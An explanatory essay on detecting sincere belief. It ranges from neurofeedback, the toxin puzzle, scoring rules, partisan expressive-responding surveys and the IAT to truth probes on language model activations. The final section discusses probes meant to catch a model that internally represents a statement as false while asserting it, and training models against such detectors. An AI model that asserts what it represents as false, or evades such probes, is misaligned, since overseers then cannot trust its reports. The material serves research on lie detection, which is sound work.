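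### Rewarding a brain pattern

Neurofeedback experiments test what happens when a reward depends directly on brain activity. A participant lies in a scanner, software analyzes their brain activity within seconds, and a display shows how well it matches a target pattern. People can sometimes learn to produce the pattern without knowing what it represents.

In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016), Cortese, Amano and colleagues first scanned the brains of 17 people as they watched moving dots, judged whether the dots were drifting left or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers trained software to distinguish high from low confidence using patterns of activity in the frontal and parietal lobes. Ten people then did the neurofeedback training. The researchers told them to change their brain activity to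 make a disc on the screen as large as possible, and paid them more for a larger disc. On two days, the disc grew when a person's activity resembled their own high-confidence pattern, and on two other days, at least a week apart, it grew when the activity resembled their low-confidence pattern. Half the group did the high-confidence training first.

Confidence moved in the intended direction in 16 of the 20 cases, which would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. In the first week, high-confidence training raised the ratings by about 0.4 points. Low-confidence training had a smaller effect, and both kinds worked less well in the second week. Participants' accuracy at judging the dots did not change. After the high-confidence training, their confidence rose mainly on wrong answers, so it became a poorer guide to whether they were right. When asked which training they had received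 first, five guessed correctly, four guessed wrongly and one gave no usable answer.

Cortese and colleagues doubt that the training changed only the ratings and not the confidence itself, partly because the participants didn't know the purpose of the training and partly because a general habit of giving higher ratings would have affected right and wrong answers alike. They concede that the question is hard to settle by experiment, and that the training may also have affected how people reported their confidence. As a further test, they suggest checking whether people who report less confidence in what they saw also give it less weight when they combine it with other information. This would be better evidence than another rating, because it checks whether the altered state does what confidence normally does.

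Researchers have also used the method to change what people like. *Neurofeedback*, a 2024 article on how people could abuse the technique, describes an experiment in which training made some participants like certain neutral faces more and made others like them less. Their opinions of other faces did not change.

Someone can fake a signal by producing it without the belief, but the participants in Cortese and colleagues' neurofeedback experiment seem to have produced the signal and also become more confident. Rewarding the signal had apparently changed the underlying state, without giving them any better reason to be confident. Confidence about dots is far from a conviction about killing, and the training required hours of direct feedback. Developers who train a language model against a detector create a comparable situation, in which either the signal or the underlying state may change.

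### Rewarding the belief itself

If nobody could fool the scanner, an applicant who wanted an exemption could get it only by becoming a pacifist. Philosophers have long asked whether someone can adopt a belief because he wants what holding it would bring him.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner that you trust completely will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

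Once the money has arrived or failed to arrive, you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. You know this now, so you expect to change your mind, which means you don't really intend to drink it. You could get around this by promising someone you will drink it, or hiring a killer to shoot you if you don't, but the contract forbids such arrangements. Gritting your teeth and muttering "I will drink that toxin" doesn't help either. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, which depend on a person's reasons for acting. The million dollars is a reason to have the intention but not a reason to drink. He thinks belief is similar, because evidence limits what people can believe.

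A cruder scanner might detect the muttering and trigger the payment. An applicant who recites pacifist thoughts on cue is doing much the same thing, so the board would need a scanner that could distinguish a disposition from a sentence in someone's head. The scanner would also have to test for belief rather than intention, because a frightened man can sincerely intend never to fight without believing that killing is wrong.

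The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody can believe something just by deciding to, and that this isn't merely a fact about human psychology, like people's inability to blush at will. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a set of course notes, finds two arguments in his essay. Before acquiring the "belief", a fully aware person who chose it regardless of its truth couldn't seriously think of it as a belief, because beliefs are supposed to represent reality. Afterward, they couldn't regard it as true while knowing that they had adopted it whether or not it was true.

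The notes contain several objections. People may be able to choose what to believe when the evidence doesn't settle a question, and then they wouldn't be believing against the evidence. The phrase "irrespective of truth" is also ambiguous, since someone might choose to acquire a belief without caring about truth, yet the belief itself could still aim at truth. The second argument works only if people who could believe at will could recognize particular cases of doing so. But people know that they forget things, even though nobody can point to a fact they have forgotten and still don't remember.

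*Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015) defends the opposite position and considers beliefs whose truth depends on someone holding them. A man's belief that he will never fight might help make itself true, but his belief that killing is wrong does not. The first objection matters more to a draft board because many thoughtful people find the arguments for and against pacifism inconclusive. Williams's conclusion may therefore be weakest for the convictions that boards ask about.

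Even if Williams is right, people can change their beliefs indirectly. If someone pays you to believe that the lights are on, you can turn them on. Blaise Pascal describes a slower method for acquiring religious faith in his *Pensées*, where he argues that betting on God's existence risks a finite stake for an infinite gain. His imaginary unbeliever accepts the argument but says he is made in such a way that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to imitate people who once had the same difficulty, by taking holy water, having masses said and acting in every way as if he believed. Pascal says this "will naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness," and the unbeliever replies that he is afraid of exactly that.

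Pascal thought that most conviction comes from custom, which "bends the automaton" and persuades the mind without its thinking. In another fragment, though, he names reason, custom and inspiration as the sources of belief, and says that Christianity doesn't accept those who believe without inspiration as its true children. He also calls it superstition to rely on outward observances alone. By his standard, the unbeliever's masses could prepare him for faith but couldn't complete it.

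### Whether a belief acquired for reward is sincere

A man who follows similar advice might join a Quaker meeting two years before his draft board hearing, purely to avoid the army. He attends every week, makes friends there, reads what they read, and comes to think they are right about war. When he tells the board that all killing is wrong, he believes it, so a perfect detector of sincerity should pass him despite his original motive.

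The reason someone first looked into an idea can differ from the reason they now accept it. So even if the applicant started out wanting to avoid the draft, his conviction may not rest on expediency, which four justices in *Welsh* ruled out as the sole basis for an exemption. A man raised by Quakers also owes his conviction to something other than its truth, and boards don't count his childhood against him. Williams's second argument helps to distinguish conviction from expediency by whether the applicant can regard the basis of his belief as a reason to think it true. He has such a basis if he can say "I came here to avoid the draft, and then they convinced me," but if he can say only that the belief will get him exempted, he probably doesn't hold it.

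His motive still matters as evidence. A man with a strong incentive to convert is more likely to be pretending, or to have converted only partly, so that he talks like a pacifist but has few of a pacifist's reactions. If he would drop the belief as soon as the draft ended, he may have been acting all along. Giving it up gradually would be weaker evidence of pretense, because people also lose sincere beliefs when they leave the friends who share them.

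A government might object to the exemption even if every convert were sincere. It may have meant to spare people who already could not fight in good conscience, and the reward would have produced more of them. In the cobra story, people brought in real dead cobras, and the officials' mistake was to pay for something that people could breed. A legislature could require an applicant to show that he held his conviction before he had anything to gain from it. The board would then have to find out what he believed years earlier, which a scan made at the hearing would not record.

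## Bets, costs and choices as evidence of belief and value

Economists, psychologists and political scientists have used bets and other tests of behavior to learn what people believe and want, without needing a brain scanner. A bet pays people for being right about the world, which gives them a reason to say what they think is true, whereas paying them to hold a particular belief gives them a reason to fake it.

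### Paying for an honest probability

If a man accepts an even-money bet that a war will start this year, he presumably puts the chance above 50 percent, but it could be 51 percent or 99. A scoring rule gets a more exact answer. He states a probability r, and at the end of the year he receives

1 − (x − r)²

dollars, where x is 1 if a war started and 0 if it didn't. Suppose he privately thinks the probability is p. His expected payment is

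p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p + 2pr − r²

The slope of this expression as r changes is 2p − 2r, which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p. The expected payment is therefore highest when r = p, meaning he reports exactly what he thinks. The expression also equals 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², so a false report lowers his expected payment by the square of its distance from his real opinion. If p is 0.7, he can expect 79 cents for reporting 70 percent, 75 cents for 50 percent and 70 cents for 100 percent.

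The squaring is essential. If the payment were 1 − |x − r|, he would expect (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r, which rises with r whenever p is above one half. Someone who thought the chance was 70 percent would then do best by claiming to be certain.

The quadratic rule relies on people wanting the highest average payment. Many would rather avoid a bad result, and they can guarantee themselves 75 cents by reporting 50 percent. Economists therefore developed the binarized scoring rule, in which the score is the chance of winning a fixed prize. Since the only outcomes are winning the prize or not, anyone who wants it should want the best chance of winning, however much they dislike risk.

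Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether rewarding accuracy leads people to report their true beliefs. They told students the probability that a randomly chosen urn was red rather than blue, then asked for that probability, so the students only had to repeat a number. They also told every student that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning an $8 prize. A group that was also shown the chance of winning for each possible report gave false reports 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for a group that didn't see these figures.

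The figures seem to have led students to hedge. For a student who knew that the probability of red was 80 percent, an honest report gave a 96 percent chance of the prize if the urn was red and 36 percent if it was blue, or 84 percent overall. Reporting 70 percent lowered the chance to 91 percent if the urn was red but raised it by 15 points, to 51 percent, if it was blue. The overall chance fell by only one point, to 83 percent. Some students wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50 percent because it gave them a 75 percent chance of winning either way.

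A third group learned about the payoffs gradually, from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. In a follow-up with the ordinary quadratic rule, showing students the payoff figures raised the rate of false reports from 25.6 to 39.2 percent.

This distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and his coauthors repeated a well-known experiment on competition in which people add numbers and then estimate their chance of coming first in a group of four. Among students who didn't see the payoffs, men rated their chances 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among students who saw them, the gap was 4 points and could easily have been due to chance. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concluded that the most popular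 methods of this kind discourage honest reports.

Researchers can tell participants that honesty pays best without showing them the table of payoffs. Like the bogus pipeline, this depends on participants trusting the experimenter about how a procedure works, although here the experimenter is telling the truth. The method would not help a draft board much, because applicants, unlike the students, may have something to hide. The board also would not know what to pay, since no future event will show whether "all killing is wrong" was correct.

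### Whether partisans believe what they tell pollsters

Political scientists have used payments and other methods to study expressive responding, in which people support their side by giving survey answers they don't believe. A clear example comes from January 2017, when Donald Trump's press secretary claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Photographs showed a much bigger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009.

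Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, surveyed 1,388 American adults within days of Trump's inauguration. They showed everyone an unlabeled photograph of each crowd. They asked half the participants which inauguration each photograph showed, and 41 percent of Trump voters answered incorrectly, compared with 8 percent of Clinton voters. This could have been an honest mistake, since someone who hadn't seen the pictures before might assume that the man they admired had drawn the bigger crowd. They asked the other half only which photograph contained more people, and 15 percent of Trump voters chose the one with the smaller crowd, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters and 3 percent of nonvoters.

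Anyone who looked could see the right answer, so the researchers concluded that some Trump voters had knowingly given the wrong one. Assuming about 3 percent of people answer carelessly, roughly 12 percent of Trump voters did this. *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump* (Ross and Levy, 2023) repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found the same effect, but smaller. The method gives unusually good evidence of insincerity because the researchers didn't need to know anyone's private opinion. However, it works only for claims that no attentive person could believe, which are rare in politics.

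For other claims, researchers often pay for correct answers. Whether this uncovers a hidden belief depends on the size of the bonus and how sure the person is. Suppose a partisan gets satisfaction worth s dollars from giving his party's answer to a question with two options, and privately thinks that answer has a probability q of being right. If a correct answer earns m dollars, his party's answer is worth s + qm to him and the other answer is worth (1 − q)m. He will give the other answer only if

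s < (1 − 2q)m

With a $2 bonus, a man who is nearly sure that his party is wrong (q = 0.05) will say so unless giving the party's answer brings him more than $1.80 worth of satisfaction. If he leans only slightly against his party (q = 0.45), anything over 20 cents' worth is enough for him to give the party's answer anyway. A small bonus can therefore fail to change insincere answers from people with weak opinions.

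Matthew Graham's 2026 review of this research, which PoliSciData summarizes, reanalyzed 44 American studies. Without any intervention, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed on average by 19 percent of the answer scale. Attempts to reduce expressive responding cut the gap to 14 percent. Paying for correct answers shrank it by about a third, more than most other methods did.

Payment can change answers for reasons other than ending pretense, so this result doesn't show that a third of the gap was pretense. Most people don't have a figure for unemployment in their heads, so they work one out when someone asks. A Republican answering under a Democratic president might start from "the president is doing a bad job" and sincerely arrive at a high number. If money were at stake, he might also remember that his sister had found a job easily. Payment would then have changed what he believed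 by making him think harder. It might also lead him to look up the answer, or to say what he thinks the researchers consider true.

Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, concluded that partisan differences in answers to factual questions often aren't sincere, considered disagreements, but that their causes are hard to determine. Graham's review made little progress on this. If people were answering to support their party, one might expect the strongest partisans to do this most and to change their answers most when paid, but he found no clear sign of that. Researchers might learn more by mentioning the money only after people have read the question and had time to form an opinion. A change in their answers would then be more likely to reflect honesty than extra thought. This works only for the first question, because afterwards people expect to be paid.

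### Two experiments after Trump's return

Two recent experiments on beliefs about the economy reached opposite conclusions. *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) asked Americans to forecast inflation in September 2024, under President Biden, and again in March 2025, under President Trump. Some were promised a fixed $4 and others up to $10 depending on accuracy, to be paid a year later. With fixed payments, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72 to 11.62 percent after the change of president, while Republicans' fell from 6.02 to −2.12 percent. Paying for accuracy shrank the difference between the two parties' forecasts by about 70 percent. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the disagreement to "cheap talk."

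Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes an experiment in which Graham asked more than 2,800 people in April and May 2025 to predict growth, unemployment and inflation figures. The government hadn't published the figures yet, so nobody could look up the answers. A $2 bonus for a correct answer barely changed the partisan gap, which was 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and 0.38 with it. People with a chance at the bonus spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but they wrote down much the same reasons as everyone else. Graham concludes that the gap was mostly genuine.

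The size of the bonus or the questions asked might explain the disagreement. Rholes and Wabitsch asked only about inflation, and someone who forecasts 11 percent may have no idea and simply type a number that feels bad. They also found that paying for accuracy reduced disagreement within each party. This could be because people cheered less for their party or because they answered more carefully, so the 70 percent figure probably includes some of both.

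The subject of the question also matters. Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) found in daily polling data that partisanship affected people's answers about society more than their answers about their own finances. Similarly, a board might learn more by asking an applicant what he has done about his convictions than what he thinks of war in general.

### Belief that the 2020 election was stolen

In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested in several ways whether people who said that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election through fraud believed it. They first asked some participants to answer honestly and put their feelings aside. On a scale from 0 (Biden would definitely have won without fraud) to 1 (he definitely won because of fraud), Republicans averaged 0.40 without this request, and it changed their average by less than 0.01. A version that added a warning about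 people who give answers they don't believe had no clear effect either.

In case people were hiding their views from the researchers or their own party, the study also included a list experiment. One group read four statements about the election, such as "I voted in the election." Another group read the same four plus "Joe Biden only won the election due to voter fraud." Everyone reported only how many statements they agreed with, so the researchers couldn't tell which ones. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agreed with the fraud statement. Among Republicans, that estimate was 52.7 percent, compared with 55.0 percent who agreed when asked directly. The standard error was 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest amount of pretense.

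Graham and Yair offered bets on events that nobody could dispute later. Paying for correct answers about fraud would have been a mistake, because someone who thought the election was stolen might also have expected the researchers to pay only for saying it wasn't. In November 2020, 26.6 percent of Republicans predicted that Trump would still be president on January 21. When the same people chose a ticket for a $100 drawing that would pay only if they were right, 20.9 percent chose Trump. About a fifth of those who had predicted he would be president apparently didn't think it was the more likely outcome.

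By July 2021, a rumor was circulating that evidence of fraud would return Trump to office by the end of August. Among Republicans, 14.9 percent predicted this when no money was involved, as did 14.5 percent of a separate group who chose tickets for a $500 drawing.

These results have two weaknesses. First, if everyone in the July survey had an equal chance at a single $500 prize, a ticket was worth about ten cents, and people might give up ten cents to support their side. Second, 7.6 percent of Democrats without the drawing and 8.3 percent with it also predicted that Trump would return to office. Many of them had presumably misread the question or clicked at random, and some of the Republicans probably did the same. A bet doesn't distinguish a careless answer from a sincere one unless the money makes people pay attention.

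Other evidence supports the conclusion that most of these people were sincere. A later version of the paper, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), added a third honesty prompt and reached the same conclusion. Fahey, in *Expressive Responding and Partisan Misperceptions*, found that efforts to elicit more accurate answers could backfire, and concluded that people genuinely held such beliefs. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from CCPP, a research center at Northwestern University, describes a study that surveyed people eight times during and after the 2020 campaign and concluded that people do believe the falsehoods they share.

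People who sincerely hold a belief can still differ in how firmly they hold it. Among Republicans who told Graham and Yair that fraud had decided the election, about half said "definitely" and half said "probably." When the researchers asked again later, those who had said "definitely" averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most had stayed close to their first answer. Republicans who had been equally sure of Trump's earlier claim about millions of illegal votes in 2016 averaged only 0.64 when another survey asked them again. A draft board that wanted to know whether a belief was "deeply held" could also ask twice, some months apart, although an applicant could appear consistent by keeping a copy of his first answers and repeating them.

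### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty when no later event will settle the question. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), he has each person answer a question and also predict how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share giving it / typical predicted share)

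Prelec's method calculates the typical prediction as a geometric mean and also awards points for accurate predictions. It relies on people reasonably treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A pacifist will usually expect more pacifists than other people do, so he should also expect "yes, I am a pacifist" to be surprisingly common.

Suppose everyone knows that either 60 or 20 percent of a large population are pacifists, and that both are equally likely. A pacifist is more likely to come from the first kind of population, so by Bayes' rule he puts its probability at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent, and predicts that 50 percent of people are pacifists. Someone who isn't a pacifist puts it at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33 percent, and predicts 33 percent. If everyone else is honest, the scores are:

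| Actual share of pacifists | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20 percent | −0.59 | 0.24 |

A pacifist who weights the rows by how likely he thinks each one is expects 0.11 for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no. A nonpacifist expects −0.28 for yes and 0.05 for no. Each expects to do best by telling the truth, even though nobody checks any individual's answer.

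The proof assumes a large group of people who start with the same background beliefs, reason in this way and expect everyone else to be honest. If applicants expected each other to lie, honesty might no longer be their best strategy. The bonus would also have to be worth more than an exemption from the draft, which is hard to imagine.

Researchers usually just tell people that the method rewards truthful answers. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec did so in a 2012 survey of about 2,000 psychologists, with the reward going to charity. In the group with this incentive, 1.7 percent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because researchers who falsify data have little reason to admit it and honest ones have no obvious reason to confess, but nobody knew which respondents had actually falsified data.

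### The Implicit Association Test

A person who won't report an attitude, or doesn't know they have it, might still reveal it by how quickly they respond. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998 on this assumption. In the version about race, a person sorts faces and words as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, they press one key for white faces and pleasant words and the other for Black faces and unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings are reversed. The score is the difference between their average response times in the two rounds, divided by how much their times vary. If they are faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words, researchers interpret this as an automatic preference for white people.

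People can't simply choose a flattering answer on the test, as they can on a questionnaire, but they can learn to change their score by slowing down in one round. The test's reliability is modest. When people take it twice, their scores typically correlate at about 0.5, so a single score is a poor basis for calling a particular person biased.

The test's relation to behavior is weaker still. A 2009 review by Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.27 between IAT scores and behavior or judgments across many topics. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues found a correlation of roughly 0.15 for racial and ethnic bias. Low reliability explains only part of this. If the test and the measure of behavior each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. Even with perfect measurement, the score would account for only 9 percent of the variation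 in behavior.

A correlation also doesn't show that the attitude behind the score causes the behavior. Patrick Forscher and colleagues examined this in a 2019 meta-analysis of 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The studies tried to change scores on the IAT and similar tests, for example by having people think about admirable members of a disliked group. Many of the procedures shifted the scores, usually slightly, but these shifts didn't explain any changes in what people said about their attitudes or how they behaved.

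The IAT may therefore resemble the neural signal in Dennett's locusts, which tracked the position of the wings without affecting flight. Other possible explanations are that most of the studies lasted a single session, which may be too short to change habits, and that the procedures may have changed how people performed the test but not their attitudes. Whichever explanation is right, an employer who trained staff until their scores improved would have no good reason to expect fairer hiring.

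A high score is also unclear evidence of belief. Juliet, the professor who argues sincerely for racial equality but is surprised when her Black students do well, would probably get one, and someone who knows a stereotype from films but rejects it might too. On a dispositional view of belief, an observer would have to see how each of them treats people before deciding what they believe.

### Costs and choices

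What people give up can be better evidence than what they say. A government could offer objectors several years of hospital work in place of one year in the army. If committed pacifists would accept up to six years and men who merely disliked army life would accept up to two, a three-year term would separate them without anyone judging their sincerity. But a man who was terrified of dying might also accept six years, and a pacifist with children to support might manage only one. The term a man accepts reflects how much he wants to stay out of the army and how long a term he can manage, but not why he wants to stay out.

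Economists have inferred preferences from choices at least since Paul Samuelson set out the idea of revealed preference in 1938. But a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose a combat post carries a bonus that a man values at 10, and on the same scale he values his life at 1,000. If he thinks the post adds 0.5 percentage points to his risk of dying, the expected loss is 5, and he will take the post unless his objection to killing outweighs the remaining 5. If he thinks it adds 3 percentage points, the expected loss is 30, and he will refuse even if he has no objection to killing. We can't tell from his refusal alone whether he objects to killing or overestimates the danger. Researchers could use a scoring rule to help find out what risk he expects.

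People also make mistakes in pursuing what they want. A man who calls himself a pacifist but punches someone in a bar may not believe in pacifism, or he may believe in it and have lost his temper. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that no one can settle such questions from behavior alone. They were interested in AI systems that would learn what people want by watching them, but the result applies to any observer.

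They divide an explanation of behavior into a reward function R, which says how much the person values each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions. The observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). For example, a man always chooses to carry a stretcher when he could carry a rifle. Each of these explanations fits:

| Value of rifle | Value of stretcher | How he chooses |
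|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Takes the option he values most |
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option he values least |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the stretcher out of habit |

The first man gets what he wants, the second gets the opposite, and the third doesn't care. Watching more choices doesn't help tell them apart, because someone with reversed values who always chooses what he values least will behave exactly like the first man in every situation. Any values can fit any behavior, since a planner could ignore the values and produce the behavior directly.

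An observer can't identify the right explanation just by preferring the simplest. The strange explanation in the second row differs from the one in the first only by reversing both the values and the way he chooses, and those reversals take very little to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behavior can be.

People still understand each other fairly well, because they also assume that others usually try to get what they want, that a man who curses after missing a train wanted to catch it, and that "I wish I hadn't done that" expresses regret. These assumptions are reasonable, and they quickly rule out the second row of the table. But they can't come from the choices themselves, and they help less with the man in the bar. A board would have to decide which of his actions express his values and which are lapses,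 probably by asking him.

### Using several measures together

Since each of these methods fails in its own way, a board could use several at once. Suppose it averages k scores, each equal to a man's conviction plus an error with variance v, and that the errors of any two scores have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average's error is

(1/k²)[kv + k(k − 1)ρv] = v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and averaging four scores cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single score's. If ρ is 0.5, averaging four scores cuts it only to 62.5 percent, and no number of scores could get it below 50 percent, because averaging doesn't remove the error that all the scores share.

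Evidence for a verdict is stronger when its sources are independent. Suppose a board gives even odds that an applicant is sincere, then receives three letters, each three times as likely if he is sincere as if he is not. If the writers formed their opinions separately, the odds become 27 to 1, a probability of 96 percent. If all three only repeat what the applicant told them, the letters count as one piece of evidence, and the probability is 75 percent.

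A board could also require applicants to pass every test. If an impostor has a 30 percent chance of passing each of three tests and the results are independent, fewer than 3 percent of impostors will pass all three. If the same skilled 30 percent pass every time, the second and third tests screen out nobody else. Extra tests can also exclude sincere applicants. If sincere applicants have a 90 percent chance of passing each of the three tests and the results are independent, about 27 percent of them will fail at least one.

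Combining measures that fail for different reasons therefore helps. Rehearsal can affect a written statement, an interview and a brain scan, but an anonymous survey from before the draft can't reflect coaching for the hearing, and a record of choices that required sacrifice doesn't depend on how nervous a man looks. If these agreed with the interview, the board would learn more than it would from a second interview.

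Graham and Yair tested belief in election fraud with a list experiment, bets and a repeated survey. Each method guarded against a different kind of misleading answer, which makes their agreement more informative. But all the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. If these workers are unusually careless or candid, that would have affected every test.

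## Reading belief inside language models

Bets and payments reveal little about the beliefs of a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that a model can't receive a payment and might not care about one if it could. They recommend looking instead at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They compare this to scanning someone's brain while that person considers a claim, and inferring from the scan alone whether the person believes it.

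A model is in some ways much easier to study than a person. An fMRI scanner records brain activity indirectly and with noise, but anyone with a copy of a model can record every activation exactly. A model normally starts each conversation in the same state, with no memory of the last test, so researchers can repeat a run or change one word and see what difference it makes. They can also alter activations during a run and see how the output changes, or plant a false belief by training the model on documents that state it.

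Some researchers doubt that a system trained only to predict text could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that these researchers confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favored humans who reproduced, and humans came to track the truth about many things because that helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text, but whether any model does so is an empirical question.

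### How a truth probe works

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through dozens of layers of calculation, and each layer updates a token's list using information from that token and the ones before it. The model uses the last layer's list for the final token to predict the next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability.

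Information flows only from earlier words to later ones, so in "The earth is round", the list for "The" contains nothing about roundness, while the list for "round" can draw on the whole sentence. If the model works out whether the sentence is true, the list for "round" is a sensible place to look for the result.

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads such a list. Researchers build one in four steps:

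1. They collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and save the activations for its last token at one layer, usually a fairly late one.
3. They fit a formula that turns those activations into a probability that the statement is true.
4. They test the formula on statements they didn't use for fitting.

The simplest kind of formula gives each activation a weight. If h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant, the probe's output is

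p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Suppose there were only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The sum in the exponent is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which gives p = 0.88. Fitting adjusts w and b to reduce the total penalty, which is the sum of −ln p for each true statement and −ln(1 − p) for each false one. For an output of 0.88, the penalty is 0.13 if the statement is true and 2.13 if it is false. Because the output depends on how far the activations lie in the direction of w, researchers often call w the model's "truth direction".

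To use the probe, someone runs a new statement through the model and puts the activations into the formula. The probe never receives the words, and the model doesn't have to answer a question.

### Two early methods

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes on 6,084 statements labeled true or false, covering six topics such as animals, cities and inventions. One false statement was "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, because a probe that had only learned about animals would fail on cities, and accuracy was fairly high. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta, their probes classified between 69 and 97 percent of statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer.

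Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Nobody has to know which one is true. The probe gives the two statements probabilities p₊ and p₋, and training adjusts it to reduce

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, since exactly one statement in the pair should be true. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time, which would make the first term zero. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a penalty of 0.0001, so training pushes the outputs toward the extremes however unsure the model is. CCS can therefore show at best which statement a model accepts, not how confident the model is. It also can't identify which end of its scale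 means "true", because swapping the two ends leaves the penalty for a consistent pair unchanged.

CCS appeared to avoid the calibration circle, in which researchers need to know what a subject believes before they can build a belief detector. It was often more than 80 percent accurate, and on average slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model might internally represent a statement as false while outputting that it was true.

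*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of two small models with the output of probes trained on labeled examples, and found that most disagreements arose where the model or the probe was unsure. In one disagreement, a model gave a 70 percent probability that the musician Sting was a police officer, but the probe favored "no". The probes were better at showing uncertainty, partly because they had trained on many examples of the task. The cases that would look most like lying, in which both were confident and the probe was right, were rare, except in one of the three sets of questions. On science questions, one model was right 84.1 percent of the time and the probe 88.6 percent, but a weighted average of the two was right 90.5 percent of the time, so the model's answers contained some information that the probe had missed.

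### What happened when the statements included "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained almost no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of them, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again. On scientific facts, accuracy fell from about 82 percent to between 37 and 41 percent. Five of the six probes they tested on negated statements did worse than chance.

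A probe can do worse than chance if it responds to the wrong feature. Suppose a probe ignored the word "not" and responded only to whether the rest of the sentence was true. If it classified about 82 percent of the original statements correctly, it would classify only about 18 percent of the negated ones correctly. The actual results for negated statements fell between 18 and 50 percent.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added examples, training new probes on all the original statements, including the facts themselves, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

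CCS did no better, although it trains on negated statements from the start. On LLaMA 30b, the probes reached a very low penalty, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. At two of the three layers, this was because the probes had learned to detect negation. They gave statements without "not" an average probability of 97 or 99 percent, and statements with "not" an average of 1 or 4 percent. Detecting negation, like detecting truth, produces one high and one low answer for every pair. Burns and colleagues had anticipated this problem and adjusted the activations to hide which statements were negated, but the same adjustment didn't work here.

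### Other properties that coincide with truth

More negated examples would probably produce a better probe. Levinstein and Herrmann object more broadly that a probe might find a property other than truth that matches the labels just as well. They give the example of a classifier trained to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It may have learned to recognize grass instead, in which case it will mislabel a cow on a beach as a camel.

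This is a particular danger for truth probes because researchers can only label statements they are sure are true or false, which rules out most of economics, philosophy and predictions about the future. Nearly all the true statements that remain are also widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would score as well on them as one that detected truth. The two probes would differ only on disputed questions, where people most want to know what a model believes.

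Checking for consistency doesn't solve this, because a probe that tracked whether a statement is both true and commonly believed could also satisfy the CCS penalty. If the probability that a statement is both is q, the probability that it is false or not commonly believed is 1 − q. The two add up to 1, just as the probabilities of a statement and its negation do.

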